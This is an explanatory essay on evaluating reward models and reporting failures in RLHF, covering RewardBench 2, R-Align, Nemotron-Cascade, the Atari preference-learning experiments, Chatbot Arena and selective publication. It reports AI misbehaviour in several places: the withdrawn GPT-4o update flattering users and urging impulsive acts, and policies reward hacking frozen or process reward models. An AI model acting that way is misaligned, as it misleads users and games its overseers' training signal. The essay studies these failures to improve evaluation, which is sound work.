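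The choice of prompts, benchmark or judge can change the conclusion of an evaluation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on the scores of a 72-billion-parameter reward model. On ArenaHard, where a language model judges chat answers, the trained model's score rose by 18.2 points to 89.9. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey exact instructions such as a word limit, its score fell by 20.8 points to 45.5. If the researchers had used only ArenaHard, the training would have looked like a clear success. They attribute the drop partly to the reward model, which gave more weight to qualities that people like than to strict obedience. A later round of training on instructions that a program can check raised the IFEval score to 83.3 and lowered the ArenaHard score by 3.6 points.

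### Three tests of a reward model

| Test | What the evaluator does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on labelled answers | Counts how often the reward model scores the better answer higher | Errors on answers that only a trained policy would write, and right verdicts for wrong reasons |
| Best-of-N | Has the policy write N answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and judges it | Errors on answers that are rare now but that training would make common |
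| Training | Trains a policy on the reward model's scores and judges its answers | The cause of a bad result, and whether another starting model or algorithm would give the same one |

The first test takes minutes and the last can take days on expensive hardware, so evaluators want the earlier tests to predict the result of the last one.

Accuracy can mislead if the labelled answers contain a shortcut. In one experiment in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a reward model for image captions learned from pairs in which a person had written the better caption and a language model the worse one. It learned to recognise human authors. On a benchmark where models had written both answers, it was right only 36% of the time, worse than guessing. When it picked from 16 captions, its choices described more objects that weren't in the picture than random choices did.

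Best-of-N tests the reward model on the policy's own answers, but the policy never changes, so the test covers only what it already tends to write. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that the reward model overrates. With 16 answers per prompt, the trick turns up for only 1.6% of prompts. The main preference-training run in *Nemotron-Cascade* took about 800 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight answers per prompt, or roughly 800,000 answers in total. The trick would appear hundreds of times in such a run, and each appearance would make it more common. A larger N narrows this gap because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, more answers make it easier to find one that exploits the reward model's errors. This is a drawback when best-of-N picks answers for users, but it helps a test expose those errors.

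### RewardBench 2 and the starting model

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran all three tests in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In every area except the last, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones. The reward model gets credit only if it scores the good answer highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

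For the best-of-N test, Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven other tests. The researchers had 113 reward models pick from these answers. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their best-of-16 results, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

The link to training was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with 17 of the reward models, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained on the same preferences with direct preference optimization scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the model to about 60.3. The benchmark could therefore identify poor reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones.

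Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse than this, and often failed to improve the policy at all. The main reason was that they were trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both models descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also did worse, though to a lesser extent. The gap remained when the researchers changed how strongly PPO held the policy near its starting point, and other benchmarks did not predict it either.

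Malik and colleagues don't establish why the starting model matters so much. They also report each policy's best score from any point in training, which can hide a later collapse. Even so, they give sound practical advice when they recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to your own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

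In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two generative reward models with nearly the same benchmark scores. Generative reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer. They used each one to train the same Qwen3-8B policy in the same way, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and conversation kept improving when it was trained with Qwen3-14B, but collapsed when it was trained with RRM-32B.

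The researchers then checked the reasons behind the verdicts. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The better reply is the kinder one, but a reward model might choose it for its bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points instead of being kind. The table shows how often each model was correct, and how many of its correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation.

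| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B, right verdicts | RRM-32B, right verdicts | Qwen3-14B, wrong reasons | RRM-32B, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Lai and colleagues combine the two figures into a fidelity score, the share of all cases with both the right verdict and the right reasons. For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, this is 74.7% × (1 − 0.59), or 30.6%. Across seven reward models, fidelity predicted the trained policy's average score far better than accuracy did. The next table gives these correlations and new ones calculated from the published scores of the six models other than RRM-32B.

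| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Accuracy looks weak mostly because of one failed run, the one with RRM-32B. That model was apparently the only one of the seven not built from a Qwen3 model, so a mismatch with the policy, like the one Malik and colleagues found, could have contributed to the collapse. The reference explanations are also a weak point, because the language model Gemini-3-Pro both wrote most of them and judged which reasons matched, even though a verdict can have more than one good reason.

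A controlled comparison in the same paper is better evidence that reasons matter. The researchers trained reward models on the same data, rewarding some for correct verdicts alone and others for correct verdicts with matching reasons. At 14 billion parameters, the resulting policies averaged 59.4 with verdicts alone and 61.7 with matching reasons. At 8 billion, they averaged 57.6 and 59.7.

### Ranking errors that do no harm

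Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although some mistakes barely affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out why. A policy keeps a number for each possible answer, and a higher number means a higher probability. In their simplest case, training changes the number for answer $y$ at the rate

$$\text{rate} = \pi(y)\times\left[r(y)-\bar r\right]$$

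where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ is its score from the reward model, and $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's answers. An answer with a below-average score loses ground, however far below average it is. A very rare answer hardly moves.

A wrong score is therefore usually harmless if it is still below average or if the policy almost never writes that answer. An error can even help, as in the last two columns of the table, where the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer the lowest score. The true rewards in the table come from one of the paper's simulations, but the starting probabilities are invented.

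| Answer | Starting probability | Correct score | Rate with correct scores | Score with the error | Rate with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1.0 | 0.016 | 1.0 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | 0.284 | −1.0 | −0.004 |
| Bad | 79% | −1.0 | −0.300 | −1.0 | −0.016 |

With correct scores, the mediocre answer gains probability about 18 times as fast as the excellent one. The policy soon produces little else and then takes a long time to improve. With the scoring error, only the excellent answer gains probability. By the same logic, a reward model that gives a bad answer a middling score can stall training, even if it always scores the best answer highest.

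Shang and colleagues used this result to correct the accuracy measure. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a comparison as wrong only if the rejected answer scores higher than the preferred one and at least as high as the average score of the policy's answers. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.0, the rejected one scores 1.4 and the average is 2.0. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would discourage both answers.

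The test of this measure used four small language models, each trained three times with each of 13 reward models, and a separate reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so none of these results shows that either measure can pick a good reward model.

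The correction also misses some errors, because labels on a pair of answers show which is better but not how good either one is. If the preferred answer is excellent but the reward model scores it below average, training will discourage it, and harm-aware accuracy may still record no error.

Neither measure accounts for how widely the scores are spread. Some of the same researchers found earlier that a reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives all of the policy's answers similar scores, even if it ranks them correctly. An evaluator can check for this with little compute by scoring several of the policy's answers to each prompt before training starts.

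### Claims of better prediction

Papers that introduce new benchmarks often claim that these predict training results better than old ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim for a test of whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Both answers in each pair are good in general, but only one meets that user's criteria. The best reward model scored 75.94% in its best subject area.

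For best-of-16, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and results was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for each of two older personalised benchmarks. For PPO, it was 0.37, compared with 0.14 for the better of the two. These figures rest on only six reward models, and a random ranking of six models would reach 0.37 or more about one time in four. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are reliable because each model's accuracy comes from hundreds of pairs. That makes each accuracy precise, but the correlation is still calculated from six models. They also judged the final answers on the benchmark's own questions and criteria, which makes agreement easier to achieve. The correlations therefore don't establish that the benchmark is better than the older ones for personalised answers, though it may well be.

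Reward model size is another possible guide. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best ArenaHard results after a correction for style, and about 3 points more than the smallest on a maths competition test. Coding results differed by less than 1 point. The style correction noticeably reduced the smallest reward model's gains, because its policy had raised its score largely by writing longer answers.

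An earlier study, *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), compared reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters and found a similar benefit on reasoning tasks. But the smaller one did better on AlignBench, a test of general alignment.

The way a judge produces its verdicts can matter more than its size. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that check answers to science questions against a list of criteria. One was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts, and the other was a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a small added classifier that predicted each verdict from the model's internal activity. Training raised the policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643 with the smaller judge and to 0.594 with the larger one. The smaller judge had also agreed better with the reference labels on fixed answers (0.835 against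 0.609, on a scale up to 1), so in this case testing on fixed answers identified the better judge. Among reward models of the same type, a larger one is a reasonable default, especially for reasoning, but it still needs a training test.

### The judge of the final answers

Every training result in this section depends on who or what scored the trained policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how much that choice can matter. Its experiments trained policies to write stories, using judges that either reasoned before giving a verdict or gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but a larger reference judge rated the best stories from verdict-only training higher in seven of eight matched comparisons. An earlier checkpoint of one judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy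 than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

The reference judge was a verdict-only model from the same family and had supplied the labels that trained the smaller judges, so it could have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. The researchers also asked a different language model, again from the same family, to compare 80 pairs of stories. It chose the verdict-only side 42 times, or about half the time.

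In one of the settings, 94% of the top-rated policy's stories began with the same line, which was clear from reading the stories but not from the ratings. A judge that sees one pair at a time can't detect such repetition, so an evaluator should also measure how much answers to different prompts resemble each other.

Length needs a similar check. *Nemotron-Cascade* added a step that limits extreme rewards when training with its smallest reward model. The ArenaHard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. The differences are small, but the two scores lead to opposite decisions about whether to keep the step. The later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a reward model with 235 billion parameters and still adjusts its rewards to favour shorter answers when quality is equal.

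The final judge should be neither the reward model nor the source of the reward model's training labels, and should preferably come from a different model family. Automatic judges can give high scores even to a model that returns the same answer to every prompt, so people should compare at least a sample of the final answers without knowing which method produced them.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

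Human approval isn't always a safe final test either. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

| Check before release | What OpenAI saw | Why it didn't stop the release |
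|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good results | None measured flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model | Users can like answers that flatter them |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said that the model felt slightly off | They talked about tone and style, and OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |

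Safety tests could have blocked the release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. But the release process didn't include tests for sycophancy or these related problems.

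OpenAI initially attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

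If the explanation is right, the user trial was not an independent check. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become part of the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in it. The shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published first, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI promised several changes:

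- to add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- to let problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when user trials look good;
- to give more weight to hands-on testing;
- to let volunteers try some models before release;
- to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

Neither account includes results from the new tests, so they document what OpenAI planned but not whether it worked.

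### From known failure to required test

OpenAI already knew the failure condition, that people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, but it had no test whose result could stop a release. The steps below show how an evaluator could build one, using a made-up example about flattery.

1. **Describe the failure as something to count.** The model rates a flawed plan more highly when the user claims to have written it.
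2. **Write prompts that differ only in that respect.** One version presents the plan as the user's own and the other as a stranger's.
3. **Check that the test works.** Run it on a model with instructions to flatter. If that model passes, the test is too weak.
4. **Set the limit beforehand.** If the current model fails on 10% of the pairs, the rule might be to reject a new model that fails on 15%.
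5. **Use enough prompts.** By the formula used earlier for comparing methods, an 80% chance of detecting that increase takes about 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05², or 680 pairs for each model.
6. **Let the test block the release.** Anyone who overrules it should have to give a written reason.
7. **Test the final combination.** Changes that pass separately can still fail together.

The same process can start with vague complaints from expert testers. The evaluator can ask the testers to save the conversations that felt wrong, then have other people look for what those conversations have in common. If several involve excessive praise, the evaluator counts excessive praise in step 1.

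A list of required tests can't catch failures that nobody has thought of, and OpenAI warned that its evaluations won't catch everything. Hands-on testing and gradual release are still needed to find such failures.

### Whether a fixed benchmark stays informative

Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers start choosing data and settings that raise their scores on it. This seems to have happened to the original RewardBench, from 2024. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that scores on it were typically above 90 and that a higher score didn't always mean a better policy after training. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2.

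The new format is harder, so that drop doesn't prove that developers had tuned their models to the first version. A reward model that ranks the good answer above any one bad answer 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. A better clue is that Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other people's reward models than for their own, which they hadn't tuned to the new benchmark. Tuning to the old benchmark would produce this pattern, but other people's models may also just be more varied.

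RewardBench 2 is also becoming less informative, at least in its easier form, where models compare two answers at a time. In tests by Lai and colleagues, most models scored close to 90% on this form, including several whose reasons were often wrong.

An old benchmark can still be useful for rejecting reward models. If a reward model fails a test that its developers could have prepared for, something is probably wrong with the model. A high score is weaker evidence, because it could reflect either general skill or preparation for that test. A flattery test can also stay useful for years, even when every current model passes, because it only has to catch a model that gets worse. This holds as long as nobody trains on its prompts.

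To rank the best methods, evaluators need new material. They can keep some prompts private and regularly add new ones, with answers written by current policies, since a reward model will have to score answers like these. Scores from different editions of a benchmark aren't comparable, so evaluators should also score a few older reward models on each new edition as reference points. Keeping prompts private doesn't stop developers from submitting many versions and publishing only the best result.

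Benchmark maintainers should also keep checking that their benchmark predicts something people care about. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared reward models' benchmark scores with human ratings of the language models trained with them. Repeating such a comparison every year or so, using reward models released after the benchmark, would show when its scores no longer help people choose between reward models.

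## Finding the cause of a failure and reporting it

A low score doesn't show why a method failed. The reward model may be wrong, the learning algorithm may be too weak, or the raters may have wanted something the score doesn't measure. Each problem needs a different fix, so a failure report is most useful to others when the evaluator has looked for the cause.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) is still a good model for this work. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues extended the 2017 preference method and then investigated why it did badly on some games. Their algorithms are long out of date, but evaluators can use the same tests on any method that trains a reward model.

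### The Atari experiments of 2018

The 2017 method starts from random play, so in a difficult game the raters have only bad behaviour to compare. Ibarz and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player. They then trained it using the reward model while new comparisons came in. In some runs, the program also labelled comparisons automatically by pairing expert clips with clips of the early policy and marking the expert's as better.

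"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" used nine games. Six came from the 2017 experiment. The researchers left out the seventh, Space Invaders, because they had no expert recordings of it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these games require so much exploration that a policy rarely does well without an expert's help. As expected, preferences alone led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

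A full run used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours. A simulated teacher answered most of them. The table shows the scores from full runs with automatic labels. The last column compares human labels with simulated ones in runs without automatic labels.

| Game | Expert's average | Trained on learned reward | Trained on true reward | Human labels against simulated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
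| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | Better |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | Clearly worse |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | Similar |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | Similar |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | Clearly worse |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | Clearly worse |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | Similar |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | Similar |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | Similar |

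In Private Eye, adding preferences to imitation made performance much worse unless the researchers also used automatic labels. Points are so rare in this game that most pairs of clips contain none, so the simulated teacher labels them ties. The automatic labels gave the reward model something to learn from, which may be why they helped. But they also rewarded the policy for playing like the expert, which could also explain the improvement, since imitation alone already worked well in this game.

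### Four causes and their tests

Ibarz and colleagues considered two possible causes of a bad result with a simulated teacher: the reward model doesn't fit the comparisons, or the policy doesn't maximise the learned reward. Human raters add two more, because they can make mistakes or want something other than a high game score. Running the same game with both kinds of teacher therefore narrows down the possible causes.

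The researchers checked the reward model's fit by comparing its loss with the lowest loss the labels allow. A tie has a loss of at least 0.69, however good the model is. If 80% of the comparisons are ties, the average can't fall below 0.55, so a loss of 0.60 is a good result. The loss came fairly close to its minimum in four games, including Private Eye. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, yet the policy played well. Enduro awards points continuously, so the simulated teacher picks a winner even between nearly identical clips. The reward model missed those small differences but recognised crashes, which matter much more.

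Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the game score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With simulated labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games. If they agree and the policy still does badly, the learning algorithm is the most likely cause, and an evaluator can test this by changing it. With about 3,300 labels and no expert recordings, the 2017 algorithm scored 0 in Enduro, and the one used by Ibarz and colleagues scored 1,400. In BeamRider, the 2017 algorithm did better, scoring 10,000 compared with 4,000.

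To test the effect of rater mistakes, the researchers added wrong answers to the simulated labels. Their human raters made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. Errors at that rate had little effect in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Evaluators who measure human error by counting disagreements with the true reward should read some of those disagreements, because some may reflect a rater's different preferences rather than mistakes.

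The last test compares the game score with a reward model trained on human labels to find such differences. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters marked down deaths, which the game doesn't penalise, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

This comparison also helps test an explanation for the 2017 failure on Qbert. Christiano and colleagues thought confusing clips might have caused it. The raters in 2018 missed details in short clips, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. But over longer stretches the learned reward followed the score well, and human labels worked about as well as simulated ones. Confusing clips therefore aren't enough on their own to make the method fail on Qbert, although the expert recordings may have compensated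 for them.

### Causes that the four tests miss

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it and trained a new policy on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy exploited loopholes in the reward model, so its learned reward rose while its game score collapsed. McKinney and colleagues later studied this failure in more detail.

None of the four causes fits this failure well. The labels were simulated, the reward models had fitted them, and the policy was very good at maximising the learned reward. But the reward models were wrong about behaviour that had not appeared in the comparisons. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) puts such errors in a separate category called reward misgeneralization. An evaluator should add this category to the list and test for it by collecting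 new comparisons of the final policy's behaviour. In the normal training loop, where new comparisons kept arriving, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary reward hacking.

The experimenter's own setup can also cause a failure. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the policy never learned to return to the surface. As in 2017, the researchers had hidden the ends of games from it, and the simulated teacher applied a small penalty instead. The policy could gain more than it lost to the penalty by staying underwater and shooting for longer.

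The simulated teacher labelled clips after every round of training, whereas the human raters labelled them about every twelve rounds. Old labels had already caused problems on Pong in 2017, so the delay could explain part of the gap between the two that the researchers attributed to the raters' mistakes and aims.

### Ideas that didn't help

An appendix to the 2018 paper lists ideas that failed. For example, sharing parts of the network between the reward model and the policy made training unstable, and asking for comparisons between two expert clips changed nothing. Phasing out imitation improved the score in Enduro, where the expert was poor, but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

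In the most useful entry, the researchers report that they accidentally blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings and in the live game, which reduced the policy's score to zero in the games that depended most on the recordings. Anyone who repeats the experiment and gets zero can check for this mismatch first. For most of the other ideas, the appendix gives no scores or numbers of runs, so readers can't tell whether an idea failed once or repeatedly.

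### What a failure report needs

A failure report should contain six things:

1. **The count.** How many runs failed, out of how many, and what counted as a failure.
2. **Every environment tried.** This includes the ones that the evaluator dropped, with the reasons.
3. **Any prediction.** Whether someone expected the failure, and where they recorded it beforehand.
4. **Evidence for the cause.** Which test the evaluator ran and which other explanations it ruled out.
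5. **An example chosen by a stated rule.** The run with the median score is a good choice, because the most dramatic run may be unusual.
6. **What remains unexplained.**

The total number of runs matters even when none of them failed. If a method fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

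$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 63% for three runs and 26% for ten, so three good runs say little about how often a method fails.

The rule for counting successes matters too. Ibarz and colleagues write in their abstract that their method beat imitation in seven of the nine games. In their results section, they write that it did so in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight, and under every condition in six. A reader who sees only one of these figures could easily misjudge how reliable the method is.

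Here is a report on one of their failures, filled in from the paper:

| Item | Montezuma's Revenge with human labels |
|---|---|
| Count | The one full run with human labels scored clearly below the average of three runs with simulated labels |
| Environments | Nine games; Space Invaders left out for lack of recordings; human labels clearly worse in three games and better in one |
| Prediction | None recorded; the researchers write that people might have been expected to do better in games that need exploration |
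| Evidence for the cause | The raters penalised deaths, which the game doesn't; simulated mistakes at the human rate also lowered the score |
| Example | A plot of learned reward against game score, using the only human run and the best simulated run |
| Unexplained | How much of the loss came from mistakes, from the penalty for dying and from the slower labelling |

The example compares an ordinary human run with the best simulated one, which makes the human labels look worse than they should. The paper discloses this, so readers can allow for it. The last row also suggests testing a simulated teacher that penalises deaths but makes no mistakes, which would show how much harm the penalty does by itself.

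### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Many failures go unreported. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

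As with training runs, the best of many scores is partly luck. The researchers demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two entries. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the paper still gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions.

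Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the margins of error of the two scores overlap. It estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests, and that this gain shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

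Arena is right to separate the two, but overlapping margins don't answer the criticism, because a company that picks its best score benefits from this kind of luck. The margins in the double entry correspond to a standard deviation of about 11 points. If a company entered 27 identical models and measured each this precisely, the best would score about 22 points too high on average. More votes per model would reduce that error towards Arena's figure. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

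The dispute about points leaves out the missing scores. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply skipped this issue, and that hidden scores make it harder to see how well a company builds useful models. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, published under the company's earlier name, counts more than 300 private pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

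Arena has since dealt with the luck but not with the missing scores. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), Arena now marks the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets companies test several versions, and Arena shares those results only with the company. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

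### Selective reporting in research papers

Research papers show a similar pattern. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. 93% of the papers claimed to beat the standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak baselines. It also cites a comparison in psychology, where 96% of ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the difference.

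Unreported failures may now do more damage, because AI systems also read published papers to plan experiments. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that gaps in the literature affect these systems too.

### Published accounts of failed attempts

Some developers publish their failures. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a language model trained to reason at length, describes two in a section called "Unsuccessful Attempts". One attempt used a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer instead of only the result. The researchers found it hard to define a step and hard to check whether one was correct, and they concluded that training on such a model inevitably leads to reward hacking. The other attempt used a tree search like that of the Go program AlphaGo. Text allows far more continuations than a board game does, and the network meant to guide the search was hard to train.

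The section warns that these failures don't prove the approaches can't work, but it gives no scores or numbers of runs, and it says only that the attempts came early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research projects developed, points out that readers can't tell whether the attempts came before or after DeepSeek's first successful reasoning model. The order matters because the team began with small models, on which even its successful method failed. If the team tried tree search only on small models, the models' size may have caused the failure.

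The explanation for the small models' failure is doubtful too. The researchers blame size, since models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no real progress on a maths competition test and larger ones did. But elsewhere they report training a different 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in maths, which reached 22.3% on the same test, compared with 7.9% for its standard chat version. Readers can tell that size isn't the whole explanation only because the report includes both the failure and the success.

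### Why researchers leave failures out

*Reproducibility* lists several reasons negative results go unpublished: reviewers reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, they attract few citations, and some funders prefer good news. Competition adds to the pressure, since authors may worry that admitting any weakness will give reviewers a reason to reject their paper. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers.

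The reviews of the 2018 Atari paper show that this fear has some basis. One reviewer's largest concern was that the method relied heavily on simulated preferences when human ones nearly always seemed to work worse. Another wrote that the mismatch between learned and true reward could be "really problematic". But the first reviewer still recommended a weak accept, a third raised the paper's score partly because of its careful scholarship, and NeurIPS accepted the paper. A paper can therefore report serious failures and still be accepted, though one case can't show how often such papers are rejected.

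Lack of space is a weaker excuse for leaving out failures, because the NeurIPS (2026) formatting instructions limit papers to nine pages but don't count technical appendices. Ibarz and colleagues put their failed ideas in an appendix, and so did the DeepSeek team.

Conferences have tried to make failures publishable in their own right. NeurIPS (2026) introduced "Negative Results" as a category for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines require a surprising result, an important question and an analysis that goes beyond reporting a disappointing experiment, but they don't require a fix. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP is open to a wider range of work, including methods that still produce the behaviour they were supposed to prevent.

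These venues suit a failure that warrants a whole paper, such as the frozen reward models. They do little to get a failed run or dropped environment reported in a paper about a successful method. Reviewers could help with those cases by asking every author for a complete list of the environments tried, and by not lowering a paper's score because the list contains failures.

### What readers can infer

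A paper may report no failures because the method is excellent, or because the tasks were easy, the runs were too few or the reporting was selective. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a method works on 90% of tasks of some kind or only 60%. The table shows how likely three different reports are in each case, assuming success on one task doesn't affect success on another.

| Report | Chance if the method works on 90% of tasks | Chance if it works on 60% | Odds in favour of the better method multiply by |
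|---|---|---|---|
| Six successes on the only six tasks tried | 53% | 4.7% | 11 |
| Five successes and one failure on the only six tasks tried | 35% | 19% | 1.9 |
| Six successes picked from twelve tasks tried | Over 99.9% | 84% | 1.2 |

Six successes are strong evidence if the researchers tried only six tasks, but almost worthless if they tried twelve and reported only the best six. Five successes and a reported failure are better evidence than six selected successes. Readers usually can't tell from a table with no failures whether the researchers selected the tasks. Including a failure makes the successes more credible because it makes selection less likely.

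The effect is smaller if the authors chose to admit a harmless failure, so it matters whether the failure hurts the paper's main claim. Ibarz and colleagues presented a way for people to teach an agent without a game score. They reported that real people usually taught it no better than a program that looked up the score, and sometimes much worse.
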